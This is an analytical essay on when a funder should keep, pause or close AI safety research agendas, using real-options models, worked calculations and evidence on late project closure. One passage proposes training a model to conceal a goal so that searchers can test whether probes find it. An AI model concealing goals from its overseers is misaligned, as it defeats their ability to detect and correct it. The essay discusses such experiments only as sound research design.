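The second kind is input-cost uncertainty, which comes from changes in prices or regulations that happen whether or not the firm invests. Suppose a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next year will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains 0.5 × (3.20 − 2) = $0.60 on average, so the firm should wait.

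Pindyck then calculated the highest expected cost at which a firm should invest in a project worth 10, if it can spend at most 2 a year and the interest rate is 5 percent.

| Uncertainty about the cost | Highest expected cost at which to invest |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 |
| Technical, with a standard deviation equal to the expected cost | 13.8 |
| Input costs that typically move 20 percent a year | 4.9 |
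| Both | 7.6 |

Large technical uncertainty makes a project worth starting even when its expected cost is well above its value, but a moderate amount of outside uncertainty more than cancels this effect.

American utilities faced both kinds of uncertainty in the early 1980s when deciding whether to finish nuclear power plants. The average plant had an expected cost of $1,435 per kilowatt of capacity and a value of about $2,000. With technical uncertainty alone, building would have been justified up to an expected cost of between $1,609 and $1,881. But regulations were changing unpredictably after the Three Mile Island accident, and this outside uncertainty lowered the limit to between $867 and $1,293, depending on how much of it Pindyck assumed. With the most outside uncertainty he assumed, it would have made sense to stop work on plants that were 40 percent complete.

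The same division applies to a research agenda, although its payoff is usually more uncertain than its cost. If the funder doubts that a central proof can succeed, it will learn little until somebody attempts the proof. If it doubts that future AI systems will have the features the agenda assumes, it can wait, because the answer will come from AI developers.

This distinction matters most for dormancy. If the only serious doubts about a dormant agenda are technical, it could stay dormant forever, because nobody is doing the work that would satisfy its reopening condition. The funder should make an agenda dormant only if it can name someone else who might produce the evidence.

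### How much three researchers can learn

A skeleton team can produce evidence of its own, though more slowly than a full team. In Pindyck's model, the expected remaining cost of the project, K, changes as

dK = −I dt + β√(IK) dz + γK dw

Here I is the rate of spending, and dz and dw are independent random shocks. The first term is planned progress, the second is what the firm learns by working, and the third is change from outside. If spending stops, only the third term remains. The variance of the second term is proportional to spending, so a team cut to a quarter of its size learns a quarter as much in a year.

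Because of this proportionality, the firm in Pindyck's main model should always spend either as much as it can or nothing, so a skeleton team is never the best choice. A small team learns as much per dollar as a large one, but takes longer to do so.

Suppose a full team of twelve researchers would produce a decisive result at a rate of 0.4 a year, and a skeleton team of three at 0.1. The full team costs $6 million a year and takes 2.5 years on average, while the skeleton team costs $1.5 million a year and takes ten, so the average cost of a decisive result is $15 million for both. If the deadline has a 0.1 annual hazard rate, the full team has an 80 percent chance of producing the result in time and the skeleton team has a 50 percent chance.

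In the earlier example, learning whether the method worked was worth $7.8 million before the cost of the team, because it offered a 20 percent chance of gaining $39 million. Neither team would be worth $15 million for this purpose alone. The calculation is more favourable if the work needed to learn the answer is also part of the later programme, as it is in Pindyck's model.

The case for a skeleton team also improves if a larger team learns less per person. Three people who choose the most informative experiments might learn half as fast as twelve, producing 0.2 decisive results a year. A decisive result would then cost $7.5 million, just under its value, and would come before the deadline in two-thirds of cases. Whether this is realistic depends on the research question. Three researchers could probably test whether a method works on one new model, but not whether it works on models in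 general.

A funder can also study the uncertainty before committing to the project. Pindyck notes that a firm can sometimes commission an engineering study before deciding whether to build. A funder could similarly pay for one experiment, perhaps by an outside group, without keeping a permanent team. This is likely to be cheaper if the uncertainty is about a single question that outsiders can test.

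#### Slow and fast learning

Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal (2018), in *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning*, compared slow and fast learning for an investor who has five years to decide whether to develop an oil field. The investor's estimate of how much oil the field holds improves over time. The variance of the estimate falls by a sixth in the first two years if learning is slow and by two-thirds if it is fast. If it kept falling at the same proportional rates, 63 percent of the original variance would remain after five years in the slow case and 6 percent in the fast case.

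They found that waiting to learn is most valuable at the beginning and becomes less valuable as the option nears expiry. Its value falls faster when learning is fast, because the investor soon knows most of what there is to know. An investor with a low estimate should at first demand a rising oil price before investing, to give the estimate time to improve. Once the estimate has settled, the investor should accept progressively lower prices as expiry approaches. This switch comes sooner when learning is fast.

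A funder has reason to review a skeleton team often at first, and to stop waiting once new results no longer change the estimate much. If the estimate has barely moved in two years, the funder needs to know whether the question is nearly settled, which calls for a decision, or nobody has learned anything, which calls for a better experiment.

The model fits outside evidence better than evidence from the team itself, because the investor's estimate improves with time regardless of spending. It also has a fixed expiry date. If the deadline instead has the same chance of arriving each year, the average time remaining stays constant, so the value of waiting falls only as the funder learns.

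### Noisy evidence and false alarms

Most evidence about a research agenda is not decisive. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agenda is needed, or odds of 1 to 4. A test then gives a positive result that is four times as likely if the agenda is needed as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 4 to 4, which is a probability of 50 percent. If the funder reopens every agenda that reaches 50 percent, half of the reopenings will be false alarms.

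The funder pays the re-entry cost again for each false alarm. In the running example, reopening an agenda costs $3 million if a skeleton team was kept and $15 million if the team was closed. With one false alarm for every correct reopening, the funder pays $6 million or $30 million in re-entry costs for each agenda that was needed. The programme costs another $18 million each time, and a finished agenda is worth $60 million if needed and nothing otherwise. A second, independent positive result of the same strength would raise the probability that the agenda is needed to 80 percent.

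| Expected value of reopening ($ million) | After one positive result (50 percent) | After two positive results (80 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| From a skeleton team | +9 | +27 |
| From closure | −3 | +15 |

A funder who kept a skeleton team can act on the first positive result, but one who closed the agenda should wait for the second. If a false alarm becomes obvious after one year and the funder then stops the programme, reopening after one positive result is worth $15 million with a skeleton team and $3 million from closure. The funder still loses the re-entry cost if the alarm is false.

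Even when the funder could act on the first result, waiting for the second may be worth more. If the second result takes a year and comes whatever the funder does, keeping the team for that year and then deciding is worth 0.5 × 27 − 1.5 = $12 million, compared with $9 million from reopening immediately. But if the delay would make the finished work too late in more than one case in eight, the funder should reopen after the first result.

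Two positive results count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Two tests of the same AI model, or two articles about the same test, may repeat the same error. A funder who multiplied the odds by four for each result would reopen the team too soon.

A funder may also be unsure how large the reopened programme should be. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) considers an investor choosing between a small project and a large one. When the two look equally good, the investor should wait, even if either project alone would be worth starting immediately. This remains true if the investor can later switch from the small project to the large one at the large project's full cost. Similarly, a funder who cannot decide between reopening with six researchers and with twelve may do best to wait for one more result, if the deadline allows.

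### Experiments on an agenda's assumptions

The most useful experiment tests the reason for the original downgrade. Suppose a funder moved researchers from complete reverse-engineering to probes because it expected probes to find hidden goals in AI models. Researchers could train a model to conceal a goal, then ask people who don't know the goal to look for it with probes. If the searchers repeatedly failed, the funder would have a reason to reopen the original agenda.

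The strength of that reason depends on how closely the planted goal resembles one that might arise in ordinary training. If probes miss most artificial goals but would find natural ones, a failure to find a planted goal is almost as likely when the agenda is unnecessary as when it is needed, so it should barely change the odds that the agenda is needed. Planted goals may instead be easier to find than natural ones, which would lead to the opposite error.

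Much of the evidence would come from outside, because groups that develop probes have their own reasons to run such experiments. But these groups may be slower to publish failures than successes. Someone who used to work on the dormant agenda and checks results once or twice a year could notice a failure that nobody announced, and this would cost much less than a skeleton team.

### METR's time horizon and its ceiling

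Measures of AI capability are better evidence about the deadline and about whether a premature agenda has become testable than about whether a method works. The best known is METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

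METR can measure a model accurately only if its tests include both tasks the model can complete and tasks it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a tight upper limit on its ability. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". At METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 15 months. A funder with a trigger of 24 hours could not have known whether the model had crossed it.

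A tenfold increase in the AI time horizon is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A funder that saw the first increase and expected the second to follow as quickly would have set its trigger too high.

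Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the more basic objection that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores them automatically, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes or limit resources. METR itself listed these differences from real work. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace human workers. This conclusion goes too far for a funder's purposes, since an agenda about autonomous coding systems could reasonably depend on a measure of autonomous coding. But the objection is strong for any agenda that depends on AI systems having good judgement.

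METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

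Longer tasks help with the ceiling, but tests of judgement may give funders better triggers. For an agenda about AI systems that can direct research, "METR's staff find an AI-designed evaluation useful" is a more relevant reopening condition than a task length in hours. METR's staff would still have to judge the result, and one success could be luck, so the funder might require several.

#### Evidence that a funder cannot see

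Some of the best evidence about AI progress stays inside AI companies. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's study of Anthropic, which caused several forecasters to revise their dates, used results from three internal models that were better than any public one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that AI had improved suddenly once, without lasting acceleration, but he thinks the internal models make that argument untenable.

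The published conclusion is difficult to turn into a trigger, because a funder waiting for Anthropic's rate of progress to double could not tell whether it had. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the rate at between 1.3 and 3 times its earlier level and warned that its index, which measures easily checked tasks, might overstate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

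A funder outside the companies therefore has a lower evidence rate than the people inside them, or receives the same evidence later. At a deadline hazard of 0.35, the deadline has a 16 percent chance of arriving during a six-month delay. A former team member who now works at an AI company might know earlier that the agenda is needed, but may not be free to tell the funder. The funder could instead ask the company to agree in advance to report when a model passes a specified test, without disclosing how the model works.

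## A worked comparison of a skeleton team, a dormant agenda and closure

A close deadline makes a two-year head start more valuable, but it also leaves less time for the evidence that would justify using it. To see which effect is stronger, a funder has to combine re-entry cost, the deadline and the evidence rate in one calculation, as the model below does. The model is an illustration with invented inputs and comes from no published source.

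### The formula

Suppose the funder has stopped the full programme and is waiting for decisive evidence on whether to reopen it. As before, that evidence arrives at rate λ and the deadline arrives at hazard rate h. The evidence favours reopening with probability p, and keeping the option open costs c a year.

If the evidence is favourable, the agenda has a reopening value of

max(0, We^(−hT) − F)

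where W is what the finished work is worth to the funder, T is the number of years from the decision to reopen until the work is finished, and F is the money spent on rebuilding. The term e^(−hT) is the chance of finishing before the deadline. The value cannot be negative, because a funder who expected to lose money would leave the agenda alone.

Let Δ be the reopening value of a skeleton team or dormant agenda minus the reopening value after closure, and let V be what the option is worth over closure today. In a short period dt, the funder pays c dt. Favourable evidence arrives with probability λp dt and brings a gain of Δ. Unfavourable evidence or the deadline ends the wait with no gain. Otherwise the funder is back where it started, so

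V = −c dt + λpΔ dt + (1 − λ dt − h dt)V

which gives

V = (λpΔ − c)/(λ + h)

The numerator is the expected gain per year minus the yearly cost, and 1/(λ + h) is the average length of the wait in years. An option is therefore better than closure if λpΔ exceeds c. This is the earlier rule for re-entry costs with Δ in place of the fixed saving S. The hazard no longer cancels out completely, because it affects Δ.

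The formula leaves out discounting. A discount rate of 3 percent a year would have the same effect as raising the hazard by 0.03.

### Results for five deadlines

The finished work is worth $100 million, decisive evidence arrives once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and it supports reopening one time in five (p = 0.2).

| Input | Skeleton team | Dormant agenda | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from reopening to finished work | 2 | 3 | 4 |
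| Rebuilding spend ($ million) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Yearly carrying cost ($ million) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The skeleton team's carrying cost could be $1 million, which is $1.5 million in salaries for three researchers minus $0.5 million for the value of the research they do while they wait. The rebuilding costs differ by only $3 million, compared with $12 million in the first example, so most of the team's advantage has to come from finishing sooner.

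| Deadline hazard | Mean wait for the deadline | Closure, with a fresh start after good news ($ million) | Skeleton team, over closure ($ million) | Dormant agenda, over closure ($ million) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 16.79 | −0.62 | 0.36 | Dormant agenda |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 10.34 | 1.31 | 1.17 | Skeleton team |
| 0.35 | 2.9 years | 2.31 | 2.12 | 1.22 | Skeleton team |
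| 1 | 1 year | 0 | 0.10 | about 0 | Skeleton team |
| 2 | 6 months | 0 | −0.40 | −0.04 | Closure |

At a hazard of 0.02, even a closed agenda has a 92 percent chance of finishing in time once it reopens. A skeleton team raises that chance to 96 percent, too small a gain to justify its salaries. Dormancy raises it by less but costs a tenth as much as the skeleton team.

The two-year head start becomes more valuable as the deadline gets closer. The skeleton team becomes worth more than closure at a hazard of about 0.04 (a mean wait of 25 years), and more than dormancy at about 0.087 (11.5 years). At 0.1 its Δ is $17.8 million, of which $14.8 million comes from a better chance of finishing in time. The funder has a one in six chance of collecting this gain, because the evidence may be unfavourable or come too late. In the meantime, it pays an average of $1.67 million in carrying costs.

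At a hazard of 0.35, the funder can expect almost twice as much value from the skeleton team as from closure. The skeleton team's advantage over dormancy is much larger than at 0.1, because each extra year of work carries a 30 percent risk of missing the deadline.

If the mean wait is one year, a closed agenda is no longer worth reopening, because the funder would spend $5 million for an expected $1.8 million. A dormant agenda is barely worth reopening, and the option to do so is worth slightly less than the cost of keeping its records. The skeleton team still has a reopening value of $11.5 million, just enough to justify its salaries. Above a hazard of 1.06, that value no longer justifies the salaries, and closure becomes the best choice. At a hazard of 2, the funder would not reopen the agenda from any of the three states, so any carrying costs are a loss.

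The hazards derived from published forecasts fall on both sides of these boundaries, so the choice between a skeleton team and dormancy depends heavily on which forecast is right. The two options are almost equal at the Metaculus figure of 0.11. The AI Futures Project's range of 0.38 to 0.92 favours the skeleton team, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 implies a hazard of about 0.03, which favours dormancy.

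The model also omits the salaries of the reopened programme. Adding the earlier $18 million, paid in full on reopening, lowers the value of closure in the first three rows to $13.33 million, $7.34 million and $0.20 million. The differences in value between closure and the other two choices stay the same in those rows, because the funder would pay the salaries in every case. But at a hazard of 1, this added cost makes reopening unprofitable even from a skeleton team, and the hazard above which closure is best falls from 1.06 to 0.60, a mean wait of 20 months.

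### How easily the ranking changes

At a hazard of 0.1, the skeleton team is worth comfortably more than closure but only slightly more than dormancy. The table shows how much each input can change, with the others fixed, before the skeleton team loses its lead.

| Input | Value in the example | Skeleton team beats closure | Skeleton team beats dormancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rate, λ | 0.5 | above 0.28 | above 0.46 |
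| Chance that evidence favours reopening, p | 20 percent | above 11 percent | above 18 percent |
| Value of the finished work, W | $100 million | above $47 million | above $90 million |
| Team's yearly carrying cost, c | $1 million | below $1.78 million | below $1.08 million |

No funder can tell a 20 percent chance from an 18 percent one. The comparison is just as sensitive to the carrying cost. If the research done during the wait is worthless, the team costs the full $1.5 million a year and is worth only $0.47 million more than closure, compared with $1.17 million for dormancy. Dormancy is worth more than closure even if evidence arrives only once every 16 years.

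The stakes and the chance of reopening matter in different ways. Each cell below shows how much more a skeleton team, and then a dormant agenda, is worth than closure, in millions of dollars.

| Value of the finished work | p = 10 percent | p = 20 percent | p = 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −0.80 and 0.21 | 0.07 and 0.59 | 1.81 and 1.34 |
| $100 million | −0.18 and 0.50 | 1.31 and 1.17 | 4.28 and 2.52 |
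| $200 million | 1.06 and 1.09 | 3.78 and 2.35 | 9.23 and 4.87 |

Higher stakes favor the skeleton team here, unlike in the first example, where a fresh start was never late. The team has a clear lead over dormancy when the stakes are $50 million and the chance of needing it is 40 percent, but no lead when the stakes are $200 million and the chance is 10 percent. The expected value is the same in both cases, but a funder who is more likely to reopen the work benefits more from cheap rebuilding. A good chance of needing the team is therefore a stronger argument for keeping it than a very large estimate of the stakes.

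#### When the team disperses gradually

The model assumes that a closed agenda loses its whole advantage on the first day. A gap that opens gradually, at the forgetting rate δ described earlier, multiplies Δ on average by

δ/(λ + h + δ)

With δ = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.45. The skeleton team is then worth $0.32 million less than closure, while dormancy is still worth $0.44 million more than closure, assuming the gap between dormancy and closure opens at the same speed. Even at a hazard of 0.35, where the team did best in the first results table, it is worth only $0.04 million more than closure, and dormancy $0.38 million more.

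At a hazard of 0.1, the skeleton team beats closure only if δ is above 0.77, and dormancy only if δ is above 6.8. At a δ of 6.8, half of the eventual gap would open within about five weeks. That is implausibly fast for a research group, except perhaps one whose members all had offers from the same company. So the original calculation favours a skeleton team over dormancy largely because of an unrealistic assumption about how fast people leave.

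### The best alternative use of the money

An option that is worth more than closure may still not be worth paying for, because the same money might produce more value in another grant. So far, the model is based on the assumption that a dollar spent elsewhere produces exactly one dollar of value.

If the best alternative grant produces m dollars of value for each dollar spent, the funder should multiply the carrying cost and the rebuilding spend by m. At a hazard of 0.1, with the original inputs and no gradual dispersal, the skeleton team beats closure only if m is below 2.1 and beats dormancy only if m is below 1.11. A funder whose next-best grant returns even 12 percent more than it costs should choose dormancy. The value of dormancy does not change with m here, because its expected saving on rebuilding happens to equal its carrying cost.

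Training new researchers is one alternative. A commenter on *results of an informal survey on ai grantmaking* noted that $100,000 was four to five times the actual cost of adding one person to a cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. At $20,000 to $25,000 a place, a skeleton team's $1 million a year would pay for 40 to 50 places. Some of those trainees might later be available to staff the reopened agenda, which would make a fresh start cheaper. The comment covers only the cost of a place, so a funder still has to judge what another trainee is worth.

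The carrying cost also includes the value of the work the three researchers could be doing elsewhere. If that work would be worth $80,000 a year more than their salaries, or about $27,000 per person, dormancy is the better choice. People who could be doing urgent work on current AI systems would easily exceed that amount.

### Several wrong inputs at once

Changing one input at a time understates how uncertain these results are. If λ is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the skeleton team still beats closure by $0.85 million. It also stays ahead if only p falls, from 20 to 15 percent, or only the carrying cost rises, to $1.25 million. But if all three change together, the skeleton team is worth $0.36 million less than closure.

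Published option studies rarely look for such combinations. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 journal articles that valued real options and mentioned sensitivity analysis, the practice of changing a model's inputs to see how the result responds. Two-thirds changed one input at a time, another 22 percent changed two together, and only four articles used global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the uncertain inputs at once across their whole ranges. The share using global sensitivity analysis is probably even lower among all real-options articles, because the sample excluded those that did not mention sensitivity analysis.

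Kozlova and Yeomans point out that testing one input at a time fails even for a simple product such as quantity times price, and the main term here, λpΔ, is a product of three uncertain quantities. They recommend drawing many random combinations of inputs, running the option model on each, and measuring how much of the variation in the result comes from each input and from its interactions with the others.

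A funder can calculate a cruder version by hand, using a grid of extreme cases. Setting λ to 0.25 or 1, p to 10 or 40 percent, W to $50 million or $200 million, and h to 0.05 or 0.35 gives 16 combinations. The gap between closure and the other choices may appear immediately or at δ = 0.5.

| Best choice | Gap opens immediately | Gap opens gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton team | 10 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
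| Dormant agenda | 5 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Closure | 1 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

These counts are not probabilities, since nobody has shown that the 16 combinations are equally likely. Across both columns, dormancy is worth at most $0.2 million less than closure, while a skeleton team can be worth $3 million less. But choosing dormancy when a skeleton team would have been best can cost up to $8.6 million, if evidence comes yearly and often favours reopening, and the stakes and hazard are high. A funder who doubts its inputs therefore has good reason to start with dormancy, unless it thinks that case is likely.

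### Errors in the model itself

Better inputs cannot fix a model with the wrong structure. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (Alexander and Chen, 2018) builds a general decision tree for an investor who may buy a project, then changes the usual assumptions to see how much the option's value depends on them.

One such assumption was how often the investor can decide. Most models let the investor act at any moment, whereas real boards meet on fixed dates. In one example, the project costs a fixed $1 million and its price is volatile. A cautious investor, who would accept an even chance of gaining 20 percent of their wealth or losing 10 percent, values the option at about $93,000 with monthly decisions and $49,000 with yearly ones. For an investor indifferent to risk, moving from monthly to yearly decisions lowers the value by only 5 percent.

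The skeleton team model also assumes that the funder acts as soon as evidence arrives. With a yearly review instead, the funder responds to favourable news about six months late on average and keeps paying salaries in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.1, this delay lowers the skeleton team's value over closure from $1.31 million to about $0.76 million, and dormancy's from $1.17 million to $1.07 million. On these inputs, a funder that reviews its agendas once a year should choose dormancy, and one that can meet at short notice should choose the skeleton team.

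Attitudes to risk can also reverse a ranking. Alexander and Chen compared two projects whose prices tend to return to a normal level. One returns quickly and has low volatility, and the other returns slowly and is twice as volatile. An investor indifferent to risk values the option on the volatile project at about $797,000 and on the steady one at $98,000. One type of cautious investor values them at $13,000 and $30,000. The skeleton team model assumes indifference to risk. A small funder who would have to cut other staff to pay for three researchers, and who has a five in six chance of gaining nothing from reopening, could reasonably value the option at much less.

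They also found that treating the investment cost as fixed can greatly overstate an option's value if the cost rises with the project's value. Good news about a research agenda may likewise raise the cost of rebuilding it, by making specialists more expensive. If every rebuilding cost doubled, reopening would be less profitable from any starting point. But the skeleton team's value over closure would rise from $1.31 million to $1.81 million, because the team avoids more of the expensive hiring.

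#### One gas field and five answers

The choice of valuation method can change the recommendation. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, applied five published methods to the same decision. A firm could buy and develop a gas field for $175 million, pay $20 million for the right to do so in two years, or do neither. The net value of buying that right ranged from slightly below zero to $280 million, depending on the method. Buying the field was the best choice under two methods, buying the option under two, and doing neither under one.

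The range exaggerates the disagreement between methods, because Borison also changed the inputs. Some calculations used the field's proved reserves of 100 billion cubic feet, and others used the geologists' average estimate of 145 billion. But this is a realistic source of error, since each method calls for different data. Two methods used the same Black–Scholes formula, the standard equation for pricing financial options, but produced values of $19 million and $71 million for the right to wait.

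Borison used the term "private" for risks that no traded asset tracks. For these he favoured decision analysis, which involves drawing a tree of choices and events, estimating the probabilities and calculating expected values. Whether a safety method works is a private risk. The model above is decision analysis with a random waiting time, and calling its results option values does not make them more credible.

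### Merck and borrowed volatility

The pharmaceutical company Merck is the best-known example of a firm that used financial option pricing to value research. The standard formula requires the volatility of the project's value, which nobody can observe, so Merck used the volatility of shares in biotechnology firms working in a similar field. This assumes that a single research project is as risky as those shares, although a firm may have several products and a project may fail.

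*Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making*, by Bowman and Moskowitz, examines Merck's use of real options analysis to justify investing in a research project. It concludes that the assumptions of standard option models can conflict with the findings of strategic analysis, and that users may often need to build a model for each situation. It suggests that this difficulty may partly explain why few firms use the technique.

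The gas field example shows how much a valuation can depend on a volatility borrowed from comparable firms. At a volatility of 25 percent, the option is worth $19 million, less than its $20 million price. At 50 percent, the same formula gives a value of about $41 million, and the firm should buy it. Someone who wanted the project to go ahead could get that result by choosing different comparable firms, and the choice would look like a technical detail.

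An AI safety funder that used the volatility of AI companies' shares would be measuring changes in expected profit, which have no clear connection with whether an alignment method works. A subjective p is less impressive than a stock-market volatility, but a sceptical colleague can at least ask why it is 20 percent and not 10.

Westinghouse used a method closer to the one Borison recommends. According to *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis*, the company's science and technology centre combined option pricing with decision analysis in a pilot on 13 early-stage research projects. This combination can lead to very different funding decisions from a standard net present value calculation, which discounts expected income and costs to today's value. That is a reason to try the method, although the resulting decisions are not necessarily better.

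It is hard to test whether they are better without market prices. Researchers have had such prices for oil leases. *Empirical Evidence on the Use and Accuracy of Real Options Valuation* describes an option model that Paddock, Siegel and Smith built in 1988 for oil and gas leases on 21 tracts in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government had sold those leases in 1980, so a model's values could be compared with what buyers paid. Nobody bids for a dormant alignment agenda, and a funder usually sees only what happened after the choice it made.

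Few companies use real options. *The use of real option theory in Scandinavia's largest companies* (Horn, Kjærland and colleagues, 2015) reports that 6 percent of the finance chiefs who replied to its survey used them, compared with 74 percent for net present value. Low use is weak evidence against the method, because 70 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with it. The abandonment rate among users is more worrying. *CFO* magazine reported that in a 2000 survey by the consultancy Bain, 32 percent of real-options users had abandoned the technique that year, against an average of 11 percent for all management tools.

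Saadi, Baker and Dutta (2023), in *Management views on real options in capital budgeting*, found that 36 of 214 Canadian firms used real options, mainly to help form a strategic vision. An AI safety funder could likewise use the formula for something other than a precise value, by finding which input would have to change to reverse the decision and then focusing on that input. In the example at a hazard of 0.1, the funder would learn more from asking former members how soon they expect to become unavailable than from refining its estimate of W.

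## Whether organisations close or reopen what they keep small

The worked comparison assumes that the funder closes an agenda after unfavourable evidence and reopens it after favourable evidence. Real organisations may instead keep paying a team whose method has failed, or leave a team at three people long after favourable evidence has arrived.

### Why a small project may never end

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that many research projects should not be called real options because firms are unlikely to end them on time. Paying in small instalments limits losses only if the investor stops paying after bad news. Otherwise, the investor still spends the whole sum, but more slowly.

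The holder of a financial option can drop it easily because a market price shows what it is worth, the holder cannot change that price, and the contract expires on a fixed date. Adner and Levinthal call this "wait and see". Research is "act and see", because the firm's own work produces much of the evidence, and researchers keep finding new directions as they work. A failed experiment may lead them to a different technique, or a different use for the same one, that nobody had in mind at the start. A team whose probes miss hidden goals in AI models could propose building better probes or using the existing ones to catch ordinary errors.

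One success shows that a project can work, but nobody can prove that a project has failed for good, because it might have worked with a larger budget and more time.

Research projects also rarely have an expiry date, so the firm has to choose how long to hold the option, and its staff negotiate over the date. Option valuation makes this worse because it assigns a higher value to options that last longer, so anyone who wants to save a project can justify it by assuming more time.

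The people in these negotiations want different things. Adner and Levinthal distinguish "holding the option" from "being the option". An executive who holds twenty projects loses little by ending one, but that project's manager may lose a career. Sunk costs, overconfidence and reluctance to admit failure add to the pressure to keep projects going. Adner and Levinthal call the forces that prevent timely abandonment "option traps". Managers at one high-technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that kept surviving after the firm had formally marked them for termination.

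They propose solving this by fixing a project's permitted directions, milestones and deadline at the start. But a project that misses a milestone may have discovered something more valuable than its original goal, and under strict rules nobody follows it up. They therefore think option reasoning suits a foreign factory or a technology licence better than open-ended research.

By this standard, a dormant agenda is a much better example of a real option than a skeleton team. It has no staff to find new directions or defend their jobs, and the evidence about it comes from outside. *What makes and what does not make a real option?* (2009) similarly proposes that, in international joint ventures, only uncertainty that resolves independently of the firm affects the size of a foreign investor's stake in the way option theory predicts.

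### The case for flexible criteria

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004) reply in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also delay a project, change its scale or redirect it. They add that criteria fixed at the start are based on what the firm knew then, so they leave out whatever it learns later.

They illustrate this with an expedition that sails up an unmapped river to look for gold. The company sets a general time limit, but the captain has to choose the course as landmarks and hazards appear. The gold turns out to be closer to the coast than anyone expected, so the company builds a railway instead of relying on boats. Detailed instructions written before departure could not have allowed for this.

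McGrath and her co-authors accept that organisations often continue bad projects for too long, and that managers and executives disagree about when to stop. They regard this as a management failure with known remedies, such as public limits on spending, regular evaluation and having different people start and judge a project. McGrath had advised a company that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. Its team switched to small markets where customers would pay to solve a demonstrated problem, and the company later ended the separate venture and moved the project into an existing business. This shows that the remedies can work, but it is a single case reported by the adviser.

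In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answered that their critics had mistaken a strategic trade-off for an implementation problem. An organisation that becomes good at stopping projects will lose some of the unexpected discoveries those projects would have produced, however well it is managed.

For a skeleton team, the reply is right about flexibility. Most of the team's value in the worked comparison comes from expanding sooner, and closure matters because it ends the salaries. The trade-off is smaller than it would be for a large firm, because a funder can close the team on the agreed date and still let the former members propose any discovery as a new grant, in competition with other proposals. Some discoveries would still be lost while the members looked for other work.

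Whether good management can get projects closed on time is an empirical question, and most of the evidence since 2004 supports Adner and Levinthal.

### Evidence on late closure

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied American venture capital investments between 1989 and 2004 and found that the more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to end the investment, although expected returns declined from round to round. Venture capital firms should be good at ending failed projects, because they decide at each round whether to continue and profit from deciding well. Politics within the firm contributed to the pattern, as did pressure from co-investors and from the outsiders whose money the firm was investing. Guler suggests that safeguards against one person's bias can create these pressures by involving more people.

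McGrath (2007), in *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects*, called the result "sobering" for people like her who had advised firms to contain risk by ruthlessly shutting down failing projects. She expected ordinary companies to be far worse than venture capitalists at shutting them down.

Staged reviews did not solve the problem at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Klingebiel and Esser (2020) found in *Stage-Gate Escalation* that uncertainty made a project's business case hard to refute early on. By the time better information came, staff were concentrating on finishing the project and had less interest in updating the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the extra attention from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely.

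The closest parallel to a team with a single agenda is a drug company with a single drug. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had never developed a drug successfully were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from the first phase of trials to the second. The young companies' second-phase results were much less promising, and fewer of their candidates reached the third phase or won approval. The pattern was stronger in young companies with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable product. An independent institute devoted to one alignment method would have the same incentive, and a large grant paid in advance could strengthen it.

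Novelty may also delay closure. York University describes a study of about 1,300 early-stage drug projects in which highly risk-averse firms took longer to stop work on drugs that were the first of their kind. A new safety agenda likewise has few similar projects to compare it with, so it is easier to argue that the agenda needs another year.

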